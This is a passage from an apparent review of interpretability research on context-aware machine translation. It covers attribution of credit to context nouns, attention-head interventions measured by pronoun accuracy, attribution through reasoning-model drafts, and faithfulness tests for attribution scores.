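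The five models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. TowerInstruct and EuroLLM, which translated best, gave the relevant noun the smallest share by both methods. Yet TowerInstruct gave the context as a whole the largest share, so a high contribution from the context does not guarantee that the model is using the relevant part.

Changing the context had a similar result. When the researchers replaced the earlier sentences with sentences from another document, general translation quality fell only slightly. When they replaced the relevant noun with one of a different gender, EuroLLM's English–German pronoun accuracy fell from 30% to 22%. A small encoder-decoder model they had trained with document context reached 56% with the correct noun, though its general translation quality was much lower.

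The low accuracy makes the attribution results harder to interpret, because the researchers measured contributions to the correct pronoun, which the language models usually did not write on their own. A small share for the noun may just reflect those failures. Analyzing correct and incorrect translations separately would show whether the models use the noun more when they translate correctly.

Appicharla, Gain and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Need Context?*, used human translations and an automatic word aligner to try to establish which words should depend on context. When the previous sentence was added to the source, German pronouns had 13.4% fewer links to the English translation, while proper nouns had only 2% fewer. The researchers interpret this as a shift in responsibility from the source to the context. But adding a random sentence also reduced the pronouns' links by 8.5%,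 so much of the effect seems to come from the aligner linking similar words. From English to Hindi, the reduction for pronouns was 11.5% whether the added sentence was the previous one or a random one. These figures are therefore a weak standard for judging how much context a model should use.

### Attention to the source in a language model

In a decoder-only model, the total attention weight on the source can vary because self-attention covers the whole prompt, whereas the cross-attention weights in an encoder-decoder model always sum to 1 over the source. However, the total weight in a decoder-only model does not necessarily measure how much the model relies on the source.

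Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, investigated this by changing the attention of individual heads. They used four language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and translated from English into German, French, Polish and Russian. For a chosen pair of words, such as a pronoun and the noun it refers to, they forced a head to put a fraction C of its attention on the second word. They did this by replacing that word's score before the softmax with

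h = log [C / (1 − C) × Z]

where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the other scores. With C = 0.99, the word's exponential is 99Z, and its weight is 99Z / (99Z + Z), or 99%. The other words keep their relative proportions.

They then measured how often the model gave the correct translation a higher probability than versions with one wrong word. Testing every head and word pair would have taken too long, so they used gradients with respect to the attention weights to find the most promising ones. This cut the computation by more than 96%.

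Forcing the attention of some heads clearly improved pronoun choice. With one sentence of context, EuroLLM 1.7B preferred the correct German pronoun in 83.1% of cases. Forcing the attention raised this figure by 2.6 to 3.6 percentage points in four combinations of head and word pair that the researchers examined further. Training the heads to attend this way, instead of forcing them, kept 1.0 to 2.7 points of the gain and hardly affected general translation quality.

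Other heads already attended strongly to a relevant word, but changing that attention had no clear effect. For example, one head in layer 14 of EuroLLM 1.7B attended strongly to the English pronoun just before the model produced the German one. Setting this attention to values from 1% to 99% made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. Maka and colleagues suggest that other heads serve the same function, so the model doesn't depend on this one.

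A head's average attention to a source word therefore doesn't measure how much the translation relies on that word. Averaging over all heads doesn't solve this, because heads with no measurable effect count as much as those that matter.

The unresponsive heads may still contribute, however. Changing one head at a time can miss its contribution if another head supplies the same information, just as deleting one of two redundant tokens can. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, since a head could change the probability of the correct pronoun considerably without changing which version scores higher. A better test of whether the model uses these heads would reduce the attention of several similar ones at once and record the probabilities.

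### Reasoning models and entropy

A reasoning model writes intermediate text before its answer, which adds another part to the sequence. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) treats attributing an output to this text as a separate task, called "thought attribution", but not for translation.

The model's reasoning would make the source total harder to interpret. If the model drafts a translation in its reasoning and then copies it into the answer, the method may attribute most of the answer to the draft and very little to the source. The answer still depends on the source through the draft. A researcher would have to trace the draft's tokens back to the source, for example by multiplying each draft token's contribution to the answer by the source's contribution to that token. As in ALTI, this assumes that the answer uses everything in a draft token in equal proportion.

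None of these studies measured the entropy of source contributions in a decoder-only model. Zaranis and colleagues report totals for each part of the prompt, Mohammed and Niculae report shares for the context and the relevant noun, and *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* mainly counts how often each part has tokens among the ten highest scores. *Which Tokens Need Context?* and *Translation Entropy* (2025) use "entropy" for other quantities, which are not comparable with the entropy of source contributions. The first uses it for how much the number of aligned target words varies within a part of speech, and the second for how many other tokens could replace a source token without changing the translation.

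The missing entropy measurement would need little new work, since ALTI already produces the token-level scores that Zaranis and colleagues added up, and they have released their code. One could first compute the entropy for the same sentences with zero, one and five examples in the prompt. If the entropy stayed the same while the total source contribution fell, as in the invented table, it would be easier than the total to compare across prompts.

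The scores would also need a faithfulness test suited to these models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that when a test keeps input information with a probability based on each token's score, a method with higher average scores keeps more of the input, so its results can't be compared with those of other methods. The paper rescales each method's scores so that all methods keep the same expected amount. For translation, one would also have to apply the test to the source tokens separately, because otherwise a long set of examples could dominate the result.
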